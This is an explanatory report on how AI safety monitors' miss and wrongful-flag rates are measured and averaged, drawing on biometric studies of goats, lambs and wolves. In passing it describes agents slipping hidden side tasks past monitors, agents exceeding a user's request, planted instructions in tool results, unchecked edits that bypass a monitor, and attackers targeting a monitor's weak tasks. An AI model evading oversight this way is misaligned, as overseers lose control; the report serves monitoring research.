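# Uneven Error Rates in AI Safety Monitors and What Averages Hide

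## What a safety monitor's error rates measure

A safety monitor is a model, a classifier or a person that reviews what an AI system or its user does and flags misbehaviour. Developers need monitors because they increasingly run AI systems as agents, which write and execute code, browse the web and work through long tasks with nobody watching each step. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, November 2026) describes AI monitors as the main oversight of the agents that developers run inside their own companies.

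Developers usually sum up a monitor's reliability in one or two average error rates, which don't show how the errors are distributed. A monitor that misses 2% of misbehaviour may miss about 2% of every sort, or it may miss one sort almost every time and catch nearly everything else. A 1998 study found this problem in biometrics, the automatic recognition of people by voice, face or fingerprint. A few speakers accounted for a disproportionate share of the errors in speaker recognition. No published study appears to have run the biometric tests for this pattern on AI monitors, so the parallel is an inference, based on the fact that both kinds of system turn a score into a yes-or-no decision.

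### From evidence to a flag

Monitors differ in what they read and what they are meant to detect. Developers now commonly use a large language model as the monitor, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The monitor reviews the agent's actions (the commands the agent sends to software tools, and its outputs), its chain of thought (the reasoning text it writes before it acts or answers), or both. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies among the things a monitor should detect.

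Monitors often do better with more evidence, but there are reasons to withhold some of it. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that a weak monitor does better when it can read the chain of thought of the agent it watches. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor for the company's coding agent that reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose so that the agent cannot persuade the monitor to approve a dangerous command, and removes tool results because attackers can plant instructions in them. When the engineers put both back, the monitor did worse on their test set of overeager actions, in which the agent goes beyond what the user authorised. A version that read only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

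A monitor typically reads its evidence and then produces a score. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) prompts its monitor for a number from 0 to 100, where 100 means certainty that the agent did something unacceptable and 50 means complete uncertainty. The monitor flags activity that scores above a threshold and lets activity below it pass.

The usual way to choose a threshold starts from activity known to be innocent. In *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR had agents attempt a hidden side task during an ordinary software task, while monitors scored each run from 0 to 1. METR set each threshold so that the monitor flagged 5% of innocent runs. In one run, the agent slipped a specified phrase into a notes file, checked that it was there, and wrote it in again. METR thought a human would probably find this suspicious, but the monitor, a version of GPT-5, gave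 the run 0.03. The threshold for that pairing of monitor and agent was 0.12, so the monitor did not flag the run.

*Back to Basics* (2026) states the same procedure formally. A trajectory is the record of an agent's actions and the tool output that followed each one. Its hidden label *y* is 1 if the agent pursued a malicious side task and 0 if it did not. The monitor returns a suspicion score *s*, and the trajectory goes to a human supervisor only if *s* exceeds a threshold *q*. The aim is to maximize Pr[*s* > *q* | *y* = 1], the chance of flagging a malicious trajectory. Because human reviewers have little time, Pr[*s* > *q* | *y* = 0], the chance of flagging a harmless one, must stay at or below a chosen limit α.

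A flag can lead to human review, but Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, also mention blocking the response or replacing it with a safer action. They add that a monitor's accuracy alone does not determine whether it prevents harm. A monitor that flags a lot of innocent activity may still be useful if the developer can easily ask the model to try again.

### The miss rate and the wrongful flag rate

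In a hypothetical example, a monitor gives each of 1,000 trajectories a score from 0 to 100, with a threshold of 50. Of these trajectories, 100 contain real misbehaviour.

| | Monitor flags | Monitor passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Acceptable activity | 18 | 882 | 900 |

The miss rate is the share of misbehaviour that the monitor passes as acceptable, here 10 out of 100, or 10%. The wrongful flag rate is the share of acceptable activity that the monitor flags, here 18 out of 900, or 2%. An overall error rate would divide all 28 errors by all 1,000 trajectories, giving 2.8%, but it depends heavily on how common misbehaviour is. If only one trajectory in 100 contained misbehaviour, a monitor that never flagged anything would have an overall error rate of 1% and a miss rate of 100%.

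Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other.

| Threshold | Misbehaviour missed | Miss rate | Acceptable activity flagged | Wrongful flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 of 100 | 2% | 90 of 900 | 10% |
| 50 | 10 of 100 | 10% | 18 of 900 | 2% |
| 80 | 25 of 100 | 25% | 9 of 900 | 1% |

A miss rate therefore means little without the wrongful flag rate that came with it. Some researchers combine the two rates into one measure. *Monitoring Monitorability* multiplies the share of misbehaviour caught by the share of acceptable activity passed. In the table above, thresholds of 20 and 50 both score 0.88 on that measure (0.98 × 0.90 and 0.90 × 0.98), although the threshold of 50 misses five times as much misbehaviour.

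With the threshold at 20 (the top row), the monitor misses only 2% of misbehaviour, but when misbehaviour is rare, most of its flags are wrong. If 1,000 of a million trajectories contain misbehaviour, the monitor catches 980 of them and wrongly flags 99,900 of the 999,000 others, so only about one flag in a hundred is right. Developers therefore tend to set the wrongful flag rate first and accept the miss rate that follows.

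Data from Anthropic's coding monitor show the trade-off between wrongful flags and misses. The monitor has a fast filter, instructed to err on the side of blocking, and a slower check that reasons in writing about whatever the filter flagged. The filter alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 tool calls from employees' real work and missed 6.6% of 52 real overeager actions. Anthropic reports that adding the slower check lowered the wrongful flag rate to 0.4% and raised the miss rate to 17%. The slower check can only remove flags, so it has much the same effect as a higher threshold. Anthropic accepted more misses because constantly interrupted users stop paying attention to what they approve.

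### The same two errors in biometrics

In biometric verification, a person claims an identity, for instance by giving a name over the telephone. The system compares a fresh sample of the person's voice with the sample stored under that name and computes a score. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defined this score in its 2012 speaker recognition evaluation plan as the logarithm of a ratio: the probability of the recording if the claimed speaker produced it, divided by its probability if someone else did. If the score clears a threshold, the system accepts the claim. A false accept occurs when the system accepts an impostor, and a false reject when it refuses the genuine person. As ID Tech Wire's *FMR and FNMR* notes, changing the threshold lowers one error rate and raises the other.

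When a biometric system accepts an impostor, it makes the same kind of error as an AI monitor that misses misbehaviour. Rejecting the genuine person corresponds to flagging acceptable activity. The comparison is imperfect because the definition in NIST's *False Match Rate (FMR)* covers "zero-effort" impostors, who present their own voice or finger without trying to imitate anyone, whereas a misbehaving agent may be trying to escape notice.

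Speaker recognition and AI safety monitoring use the word "miss" for opposite errors. NIST's speaker evaluations test whether a system can detect that a target speaker is talking, and the 1999 plan scores systems on the probability of a "miss" when the target is present and of a "false alarm" when the target is absent. A miss there means failing to recognise the right person, a false reject. A safety monitor looks for misbehaviour, so a miss means letting something bad through.

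The abbreviation FAR adds to the confusion, because a high FAR is a security problem in biometrics but a nuisance in AI monitoring. In the international standard for biometric testing, summarised in iTeh Standards' *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting*, FAR stands for false accept rate. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) use it in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, a benchmark for language-model monitors, to mean false alarm rate, the share of harmless behaviour that a monitor flags.

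| | Letting through what should be stopped | Stopping what should be let through |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | False accept | False reject |
| Speaker recognition | "False alarm" | "Miss" |
| AI monitoring | "Miss" | "False alarm" or "false positive" |
| Meaning of "FAR" | False accept rate (biometrics) | False alarm rate (AI monitoring) |
| Terms from here on, for AI monitors | Miss rate | Wrongful flag rate |

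Even within biometrics, the meanings of these terms can shift. Biometric Update's *Standard biometrics vocabulary matters* gives the example of a person who truthfully claims not to be in a database but is rejected because of a false match. From here on, this report uses "miss rate" and "wrongful flag rate" only for AI monitors, as defined above, and "false accept" and "false reject" only for biometrics.

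### Cases, and averages over them

In biometrics, the natural unit over which errors might differ is the person, but AI monitoring has several candidates. In one incident that Anthropic used to design its monitor, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" and the agent issued a command to delete branches on a remote server, when the user may have meant only local copies. That trajectory belongs to a task (tidying a code repository), a kind of misbehaviour (exceeding the scope of a request), a user and a monitored model. Each of these is a case, meaning a unit over which error rates may differ.

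Developers already act on more than one of these units. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking* system card lists both a monitor for conversations and "actor level enforcement", whose unit is the user.

A monitor's errors can be uneven across one grouping of cases and even across another. If a monitor always misses misbehaviour in one task, and every user carries out that task equally often, its miss rate will be uneven across tasks but even across users. A claim that a monitor "fails unevenly" is therefore incomplete without the grouping, such as task or user.

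A monitor's average miss rate also depends on how the average is calculated. Suppose a monitor misses 9 of 900 misbehaving trajectories in one task and 11 of 100 in another. Pooling them gives 20 misses out of 1,000, a rate of 2%. Averaging the two tasks' rates, 1% and 11%, gives 6%. The pooled rate weights each task by its number of misbehaving trajectories, so it will change if the mix does.

A threshold set by an average error rate can also hide differences between tasks. METR calibrated the threshold for each pairing of monitor and agent so that the monitor wrongly flagged 5% of that agent's innocent runs. But those runs came from six tasks. If each task had the same number of runs, a 5% average could mean 5% on all six, or 30% on one and zero on the others.

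A monitor's average miss rate can change a lot with the test set. The version of Anthropic's monitor that missed 17% of real overeager actions missed only 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside the company. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports later results, after the monitor had changed. In one experiment, the monitor let through 116 of 1,053 dangerous commands (11%), while paid testers who reviewed the same commands by hand let through 86%. It missed 7% of synthetic attacks from the safety company Apollo Research, but Anthropic warned readers not to take that as the miss rate on real traffic. The method used to generate the attacks can matter even more. UK AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) reports that a single monitor missed anywhere from 0.2% to 23% of successful attacks, depending on the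 method.

Some differences between cases are due only to chance. If a monitor has a 2% chance of missing any misbehaving trajectory and is tested on 50 tasks with 20 such trajectories each, then on average about 33 tasks will show no misses, about 14 will show one (a rate of 5%) and about three will show two or more. A third of the tasks would then account for every error, although no task is harder than another. A second monitor that misses all 20 trajectories in one task and none elsewhere has the same 2% average, but the difference between its tasks is lasting. New trajectories from the same tasks would distinguish the two monitors, because the first monitor's misses would be scattered at random across the tasks again, while the second's would stay concentrated in the hard task. Rerunning the monitors on the old trajectories would not distinguish them, since that tests only the randomness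 in each monitor's own scoring.

Real data are often harder to judge. Anthropic's 17% miss rate on overeager actions represents about nine misses in 52 actions, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. Chance is still a poor explanation for the gap between 17% and 5.7%. If the true miss rate on the overeager actions were 5.7%, nine or more misses would occur in only about one in 400 such tests. The gap probably reflects a lasting difference, but not necessarily one between kinds of misbehaviour, because one set came from real sessions and the other was synthetic.

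Even when a developer measures it carefully on a large test set, a 2% average miss rate does not settle how likely the monitor is to miss the next case. In use, the monitor will be applied to tasks, users and models that were not in the test.

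## The view that one average error rate is enough

Many published figures for monitors are single averages. The benchmark by Yang and colleagues covers misbehaviour as different as permission violations and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), but defines a single miss rate for each monitor. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which tests filters against attempts to talk a model into giving harmful help, reports that the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations sampled from Claude.ai, or about 19 extra refusals. The figure would be the same whether all 19 concerned chemistry homework or each concerned a different topic.

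The view that such an average is enough is mostly implicit in leaderboards and headline figures like these, but there is a good argument for it that starts from expected harm.

### Expected harm

Suppose an agent will misbehave *n* times, and every act that the monitor misses does the same harm *h*. If the monitor misses act *i* with probability *pᵢ*, the expected harm is

*h*(*p₁* + *p₂* + … + *pₙ*) = *h* × *n* × *p̄*,

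where *p̄* is the average of the *n* probabilities. The individual probabilities drop out. The acts do not even have to be independent, because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values. Misses may come in clusters without changing the expected total.

Consider two hypothetical monitors. Monitor A misses 2% of misbehaviour in every task. Monitor B misses only 0.1% in 95% of tasks but 38.1% in the other 5%, the hard tasks. If misbehaviour is equally common in all tasks, B's average miss rate is

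(0.95 × 0.1%) + (0.05 × 38.1%) = 2%.

About 95% of B's misses fall in 5% of tasks. Even so, each monitor will miss an average of 20 out of 1,000 acts of misbehaviour. A developer who cares only about the expected number of misses has no reason to prefer A to B.

Many practical decisions require little more than an average error rate. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, its coding monitor blocked 800 dangerous commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only six that the monitor let through. The gap is so wide that a breakdown by type of command would probably not change anyone's choice between the monitor and an ordinary human reviewer. An average also takes much less test data to estimate than a separate rate for every task.

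The same arithmetic applies to wrongful flags, where it is often more plausible to assume that each error does equal harm. According to Anthropic, a wrongful flag in its coding tool usually leads to one retry, because the agent looks for another way to do the job. At a wrongful flag rate of 0.4%, 10,000 acceptable tool calls would therefore lead to about 40 retries. But wrongful flags concentrated in one session do more harm than the same number spread over many, because the tool stops and asks the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

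### Uneven miss rates can make the total more predictable

A developer may also care about the risk of an unlucky year, in which the monitor misses far more than expected. For a fixed set of tasks, such a year is less likely with an uneven monitor than with an even one that has the same average error rate.

Suppose an agent misbehaves exactly once in each of *n* tasks, and the misses are independent. An act that the monitor misses with probability *pᵢ* adds *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*) to the variance of the total number of misses. The sum of these terms, which Tang and Tang (2019), in *The Poisson binomial distribution*, give in a more convenient form, is

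*n p̄*(1 − *p̄*) − Σ(*pᵢ* − *p̄*)².

The part before the minus sign is the variance if every task had the average miss rate. The part after it measures how far the tasks' rates differ from the average and can only reduce the variance. Nedelman and Wallenius (1986), in *Bernoulli Trials, Poisson Trials, Surprising Variances, and Jensen's Inequality*, remark that many authors have called this reduction surprising. An extreme example makes it less so. If a monitor always misses misbehaviour in two tasks out of 100 and never misses it in the other 98, the total number of misses will be exactly two every time, because the outcome in each task is certain.

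Monitors A and B differ in the same way, though less sharply. Over 100 tasks, of which five are hard for B, the variance in the number of misses is 1.96 for A and 1.27 for B. The chance of five or more misses is about 5% for A and 1.5% for B.

This also answers part of an objection to the argument from expected harm. Ten misses might do more than ten times the harm of one, perhaps because the staff who respond to incidents can handle only a few at once. Harm is then a convex function of the number of misses, so each further miss adds more harm than the one before. Tang and Tang state a theorem of the statistician Wassily Hoeffding that applies here. If the acts are independent and their average miss rate is fixed, the expected value of any convex function of the number of misses is greatest when all the miss rates are equal. On a fixed set of tasks with one act in each, expected harm would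 therefore be lower with B than with A.

The theorem applies only when the number of hard tasks in the set is known and constant. If a developer's tasks are instead drawn at random from a large pool, that number varies. With one act in each task, every act then has a 2% chance of getting past either monitor, so the totals under A and B have exactly the same distribution and B has no advantage. If the agent misbehaves several times within one task, B can do much worse than A, as the calculations below show.

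### A guarantee on the average

Developers can do more than measure an average on a test set. Under some conditions they can guarantee it. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, study a monitor that follows a language model's output as the model produces it. At each step a separate model, the verifier, scores how safe the output looks so far, and the monitor raises an alarm as soon as the score falls below a threshold. (A low score is the bad sign here, unlike the suspicion scores described earlier.)

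To limit the miss rate, the developer chooses a ceiling ε and collects *n* outputs that people or a trusted model have labelled unsafe. The developer then picks the lowest threshold that satisfies

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ ε,

where *k* is the number of those *n* outputs that the monitor would miss. With 99 unsafe outputs and a ceiling of 5%, the monitor may miss at most four.

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method. It works because, if a new unsafe output from the same source is added to the 99 and all 100 are ranked by the lowest safety score each received at any step, the new output is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The monitor misses an output only if its lowest score is at or above the threshold, which is true of at most four of the original 99. The monitor can therefore miss the new output only if it ranks among the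 five highest of the 100, which has a probability of 5%.

This argument does not depend on how the verifier works or how its scores are distributed. In one test of the method, Angelopoulos and colleagues set out to limit the share of polyp pixels that an image model would miss in pictures of the gut to 10%. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the model missed an average of 9.87%.

Schirmer and colleagues tested the version for miss rates on solutions to mathematics problems, counting wrong answers as unsafe. The miss rate stayed within the ceiling, but low ceilings led to many wrongful flags. On conversations with harmful content, they controlled the wrongful flag rate instead. The monitor then caught nearly all harmful outputs in a dataset for which its verifier had been specially trained, but less than 80% in another, where the verifier was a general-purpose safety classifier. Even when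 one error rate is guaranteed, the other still depends on the verifier's quality.

The guarantee also holds only on average over outputs. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states that, for the general method, the expectation is over both the calibration data and the new data point. Schirmer and colleagues offer a stronger version, in which the miss rate stays below the ceiling for all but a small fraction of the calibration sets a developer might collect. This protects against an unlucky calibration set, but the miss rate it limits is still an average over outputs. Monitor B could have a valid 2% guarantee and still miss 38.1% of misbehaviour in its hard tasks.

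Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) note in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that many applications need predictions that are valid for a given individual, but that no method can guarantee this exactly for every input without assumptions about the distribution of the data. A developer with a short list of tasks could calibrate a separate threshold for each one, but for a ceiling of 2%, the formula above requires at least 49 labelled examples of misbehaviour from each task, even if the monitor misses none of them.

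### The conditions

One average error rate determines the expected harm and the likelihood of a disaster only if four conditions hold. Deployment must have the same mix of tasks as the test, and each miss must do equal harm. No task can involve repeated misbehaviour, and nobody can choose the task based on the monitor's weaknesses.

A monitor's error rate can depend heavily on the mix of tasks. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested Anthropic's coding monitor on 128 prompts about running software systems. Each prompt made the user's intention clear, but not the exact target of the action or its risk. The monitor missed 81.0% of the actions it should have blocked, compared with the 17% Anthropic had reported for real overeager actions. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap to the different workload and see no contradiction between the figures.

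Part of the gap arose because the monitor never evaluated 36.8% of the actions. Anthropic's tool lets the agent edit files inside the user's project without a check, and agents sometimes used such edits to get the same effect as a dangerous command. Among the 160 actions the monitor evaluated, it still missed 70.3% of those it should have blocked and wrongly flagged 31.9% of the acceptable ones. Ji and colleagues chose ambiguous situations, so 81.0% is a poor estimate for ordinary use, but 17% is also a poor estimate for a company whose engineers often give vague instructions about shared servers.

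Human reviewers have the same problem. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so their average applies only to sessions of similar lengths. The monitor's catch rate did not change with session length.

Developers often cannot check whether a test resembles deployment. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI cannot yet confidently measure its monitor's miss rate on open-ended real traffic. To measure that rate, a developer would need to know about the misbehaviour the monitor missed.

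Equal harm is plainly false for coding agents. When Anthropic graded real sessions for severity, its scale ran from 0 for something like overwriting a scratch file, through 7 for deleting rows from a production database, to 10 for leaking a company's entire source code. Defenders of the average can relax this condition, though. If act *i* would do harm *hᵢ*, the expected harm per act is the average of *hᵢpᵢ*, which equals

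*h̄p̄* + cov(*h*, *p*).

The covariance, cov(*h*, *p*), is positive if the monitor tends to miss more of the acts that do more harm. If harm and miss rate are unrelated, it is zero, and the average miss rate and the average harm are enough. Otherwise, the average can mislead badly. Suppose a miss does 10 units of harm in one of B's hard tasks and 1 unit elsewhere. The expected harm per act is then 0.029 under A and 0.191 under B, more than six times as much, although both miss 2% of acts.

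Anthropic's severity data give the average some support. Among sessions that a safety pipeline had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the monitor. The monitor did better than manual approval at every severity level, as it had on the simple average. This comparison covers only flagged sessions, so it leaves out any harm that both the monitor and the pipeline missed.

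If an attacker can find the hard tasks and choose them, the relevant figure for B is its miss rate on those tasks, 38.1%. Repeated exposure can happen without an attacker, and its effects are less obvious.

### Several acts in one task

Suppose an agent gets a task at random and misbehaves several times within it. Assume that, once the task is given, the monitor's misses are independent of one another. If the agent's plan needs five unauthorised steps, and a flag on any of them would lead the developer to stop it, then the plan succeeds only if the monitor misses all five. Under A the probability is

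0.02⁵ = 0.0000000032,

or 3.2 in a billion. Under B it is

(0.95 × 0.001⁵) + (0.05 × 0.381⁵) ≈ 0.0004,

or about 4 in 10,000. That is roughly 125,000 times as likely, with the same average miss rate. Almost all of the probability comes from the one chance in 20 that the task is hard.

Now suppose that a single miss is enough to do the damage, as when an agent publishes confidential code, and that the agent makes 50 attempts in the task. The chance that the monitor catches all 50 is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%, under A. Under B it is

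(0.95 × 0.999⁵⁰) + (0.05 × 0.619⁵⁰) ≈ 0.90.

The chance of at least one miss is therefore 64% under A and 10% under B, so the uneven monitor is now much safer.

Both results follow from Jensen's inequality, which Díaz, Serna and Martínez prove in a few lines in *Random Variables and Expectation (III)*. If *f* is a convex function, one whose graph curves upwards, then the average of *f*(*p*) is at least *f*(*p̄*), where *p̄* is the average of *p*. A convex curve never goes below its tangent at *p̄*, so the average height of the curve is at least the average height of the tangent. Because the tangent is a straight line, its average height is its height at *p̄*, which is *f*(*p̄*).

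The chance of five misses in a row is *f*(*p*) = *p*⁵. This function is convex for miss rates between 0 and 1, so any unevenness between tasks raises the chance that all five acts get through. The chance that the monitor catches all of 50 attempts is *f*(*p*) = (1 − *p*)⁵⁰, which is also convex, so unevenness raises that chance and lowers the chance of at least one miss. For a single act, *f*(*p*) = *p* is a straight line, so unevenness makes no difference, as in the argument from expected harm. The same inequality applies when two monitors check one act in sequence, if the same tasks are hard for both.

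Over 50 attempts, each monitor misses one on average. Monitor A usually misses zero, one or two, whatever the task. Monitor B misses about 19 on a hard task and almost always none on an ordinary one. Someone who would suffer as much from one leak as from 19 should prefer B.

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Average miss rate | 2% | 2% |
| Expected misses in 50 attempts in one random task | 1 | 1 |
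| Chance of at least one miss in those 50 attempts | 64% | 10% |
| Chance that five acts in one random task all get through | 3.2 in a billion | About 4 in 10,000 |
| Chance of at least one miss with one act in each of 100 tasks, five of them hard for B | 87% | 92% |
| Average miss rate if the share of hard tasks doubles | 2% | 3.9% |

B's advantage depends on the attempts falling in the same task. If the agent instead makes one attempt in each of 100 different tasks, five of them hard, B is slightly more likely than A to miss at least one attempt, because the agent is certain to reach the hard tasks.

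Three is a more realistic number of attempts, because under Anthropic's rule an agent that kept trying a forbidden action would be blocked three times in a row before the tool referred the decision to the user. If each attempt were an independent test of the monitor, the probability that at least one succeeded would be 5.9% under A and 4.1% under B. These probabilities are close, so the average error rate is a fair guide to both monitors over so few attempts.

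The average is a worse guide when the mix of tasks changes. B's average miss rate is 0.1% + (38% × *q*), where *q* is the share of tasks that are hard for B. At the original share of 5%, B misses 2% of misbehaviour. If the share doubles to 10% in deployment, B misses 3.9%, although its performance on each task is unchanged. A still misses 2%. A statistical guarantee of 2%, calibrated on the old mix, would no longer apply to B, because the new outputs would come from a different distribution than the calibration data.

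## The view that errors belong to particular cases

Monitor B, with its few hard tasks, is hypothetical, but some real biometric systems resemble it. Speaker recognition engineers had long believed that their systems worked well for most people and badly for a few. They called the first group sheep and the second goats. If they were right, a system's average error rate combines many personal error rates that persist from one test to the next, so it depends on who is tested.

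In an analysis of data from NIST's 1997 speaker recognition evaluation, the false accept rate varied ninefold between random groups of speakers, even with the false reject rate held constant. Doddington, Liggett and colleagues (1998), in *SHEEP, GOATS, LAMBS and WOLVES*, cite this result as evidence that the average does not give the complete picture. Luck could explain some of the spread, so they used the 1998 evaluation, with 500 speakers and 12 recognition systems, to test whether speakers really differed.

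### Four kinds of speaker

Doddington and colleagues defined four kinds of speaker.

| Animal | Definition | Effect on errors |
|---|---|---|
| Sheep | The default speaker, for whom systems work reasonably well | Few errors |
| Goat | A speaker who is particularly difficult to recognise | More false rejects |
| Lamb | An enrolled speaker as whom a randomly chosen person is exceptionally likely to pass | More false accepts |
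| Wolf | A speaker who is exceptionally likely to pass as someone else | More false accepts |

Lambs and wolves both lead to one person's voice being accepted as another's. A lamb is someone almost anyone can pass as, while a wolf can pass as almost anyone. If Anna's voice passes as Beth's, Beth may be a lamb or Anna may be a wolf. Each impostor trial in the study compared one person's ordinary telephone speech with another person's stored voice, and nobody was trying to imitate anyone. However, an attacker who could identify lambs or recruit wolves might exploit either.

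### Three hypotheses and three tests

Each trial produces a score *S*(*i*, *j*, *k*), where *i* is the recording, *j* is the person speaking and *k* is the person whom the speaker claims to be. If *j* = *k*, the trial is genuine. Otherwise it is an impostor trial. Scores vary from one recording to the next, so each pair of speaker and claimed identity has its own distribution of scores. Doddington and colleagues tested three null hypotheses, one for each kind of problem speaker:

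- No goats: in genuine trials, the distribution of scores is the same for every speaker.
- No lambs: in impostor trials, the distribution does not depend on the claimed identity *k*, whoever is speaking.
- No wolves: in impostor trials, the distribution does not depend on the speaker *j*, whichever identity that person claims.

These hypotheses are about scores, not errors. Dunstone and Yager (2009), in *Biometric System and Data Analysis*, explain that this helps because most people never experience an error in a very accurate system, so error counts can't be used to tell them apart. The drawback is that a person's scores may be low compared with everyone else's and still clear the threshold every time.

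The first of the three tests, the F-test, compares the variation between speakers' average scores with the variation in scores across each speaker's recordings. If speakers do not differ, the scaled ratio of the two should be close to 1. The test assumes that scores are normally distributed, but few biometric scores are, according to Dunstone and Yager.

The Kruskal-Wallis test avoids that assumption by ranking all the scores together and adding up the ranks for each speaker. Suppose two speakers have five recordings each. The ranks from 1 to 10 add up to 55, so two equally recognisable speakers should each get about half. If the first speaker's recordings take ranks 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6, the totals are 16 and 39. Four of the 252 possible ways to divide the ranks are at least this lopsided, so chance would produce such a result about 1.6% of the time.

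Impostor scores need more care because they depend on two people. A stored voice might look lamb-like only because several wolves happened to claim that identity. The Durbin test handles this by making comparisons within one person at a time. To look for lambs, it ranks the stored voices for each speaker by how closely that speaker's recordings matched them, then adds up each stored voice's ranks over all speakers. A stored voice that ranks near the top for almost every speaker is lamb-like. To look for wolves, the test ranks the speakers within each stored voice instead. The test is a variant of the better-known Friedman test that allows for missing pairs of speaker and stored voice, which the study had because nobody can be their own impostor.

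### What the 1998 data showed

To separate differences between speakers from differences between telephones, Doddington and colleagues used only 30-second recordings of women's voices made with one type of microphone. They also required the test calls to come from different telephone numbers than the calls used to enrol the speakers. That left 535 genuine trials from 154 speakers. The official evaluation had compared each recording with only ten stored voices, too few to look for lambs and wolves, so MIT Lincoln Laboratory reran its system on every combination, which produced 399,462 impostor trials.

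The tests found evidence of goats, lambs and wolves. Among the 39 speakers with at least five recordings each, the F-test and the Kruskal-Wallis test both rejected the hypothesis of no goats at the 1% level. Those two tests and the Durbin test rejected the hypothesis of no lambs at the same level, and the Durbin test also rejected the hypothesis of no wolves.

Goats had the largest effect on errors. Doddington and colleagues set the threshold to give a false reject rate of 1% and a false accept rate of 10%. The most goat-like 25% of the 39 speakers accounted for 75% of the false rejects. False accepts were less concentrated among the most lamb-like or the most wolf-like speakers.

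The 75% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it must come from very few errors. The 39 speakers had at most 420 genuine trials between them, since the other 115 speakers had at least one each. A false reject rate of 1% would mean about four errors, so 75% may mean three out of four. Four errors can affect at most four people, so they would look concentrated even if all 39 speakers were equally hard to recognise. Ranking people by the same scores that determined the errors exaggerates the pattern further. The F-test and the Kruskal-Wallis test are better evidence for goats, because they used all the genuine scores of these speakers, not just the few below the threshold.

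The comparison between goats and the other animals also depends on the threshold. At a false accept rate of 10%, the system accepted tens of thousands of impostor attempts, so many ordinary pairs of speakers must have contributed. A stricter threshold would accept only the highest-scoring attempts, which might involve fewer people.

Doddington and colleagues found no separate group of lambs when they plotted the highest impostor score for each stored voice. One voice had a very high score, but the rest showed no sign of splitting into two groups. The tests for lambs therefore show only that some stored voices tend to attract higher scores than others. With almost 48,000 pairs of speakers in the Durbin test, even a small difference could be statistically significant. Doddington and colleagues thought it unlikely that any of the animals was a distinct class, and suggested that speakers vary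 continuously in how goat-like, lamb-like and wolf-like they are. They also said that something other than the speaker, such as the type of telephone, might explain the differences. Later work such as *The Biometric Menagerie* (2012) casts doubt on whether the categories are stable.

The study also found a correlation of about 0.26 between the lamb and wolf rankings, so one ranking explains only about 7% of the variation in the other. Some correlation is unsurprising, since both rankings use the same impostor trials. The goat ranking appeared uncorrelated with either, but with only 39 speakers, a correlation as weak as 0.26 could easily go undetected.

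### Worms, doves, chameleons and phantoms

If goats are not especially likely to be lambs or wolves, people differ in at least two separate ways, in how well the system recognises them and in how easily it confuses them with others. Dunstone and Yager combined the two to define four further types. They average each person's genuine scores and impostor scores separately. The impostor average includes both trials in which the person is the impostor and trials in which others claim to be that person, so it doesn't distinguish wolves from lambs. *How Unique Is a Face* (2021) describes the four types by how easy each person is to recognise and to imitate.

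| Type | Easy to recognise? | Easy to imitate? | Likely errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dove | Yes | No | Few of either kind |
| Chameleon | Yes | Yes | False accepts |
| Phantom | No | No | False rejects |
| Worm | No | Yes | Both |

Dunstone and Yager use quarters of the population to draw the boundaries. A chameleon, for example, is someone whose average genuine score and average impostor score are both in the top quarter. If the two scores were independent, the chance of being in both quarters would be 1/4 × 1/4, or 1 in 16. For each type, a binomial test compares the group's size with this expected share. With 200 people, chance alone would put 12 or 13 in each group. At the 5% significance level, the test would reject independence only if a group had at most five members or at least 21.

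In Dunstone and Yager's data from an iris recognition system, people who matched themselves well also tended to match others well, so most of the unusual users were chameleons and phantoms. Only three or four of more than 200 people were worms or doves. If the two kinds of match were independent, about 25 would be expected, and the chance of so few would be less than one in ten million. In a set of fingerprints, by contrast, none of the four groups differed significantly from its expected size under either of two matching methods.

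The test shows whether the two characteristics are related, but not whether anyone has a serious problem. If they are unrelated, one person in 16 will still count as a worm, and one in 16 as a dove. Dunstone and Yager stress that "poor" is relative, since the worst-scoring people in a good system may almost never experience an error. Any definition that picks a fixed share of the population has this limitation. *Watchlist Risk Assessment using Multiparametric Cost and Relative Entropy* (2020) labels the 15 people out of 568 with the highest impostor scores as wolves and lambs, so some people would get these labels however evenly the system's errors were spread.

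### Faces, typing and eye movements

Later studies looked for the animals in other kinds of biometrics. Wittman, Davis and Flynn (2006), in *Empirical Studies of the Existence of the Biometric Menagerie*, tested for goats, lambs and wolves in a large collection of colour face photographs. They found statistical evidence of all three, then looked at the photographs of the most extreme people and judged that some fit the categories. They measured how wolf-like someone was by averaging the highest impostor score from each of the person's photographs. Dunstone and Yager object that a single close relative in the database could make an ordinary person look like a wolf on this measure. Wittman and colleagues warned that they had used only one set of images and one matching algorithm, and that others would be needed to confirm the findings.

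Lambs seem to have stood out more in a trial of covert face recognition that Dunstone and Yager describe, where a very small number of people accounted for a large proportion of the false matches. In some cases, a human observer could see no reason for this.

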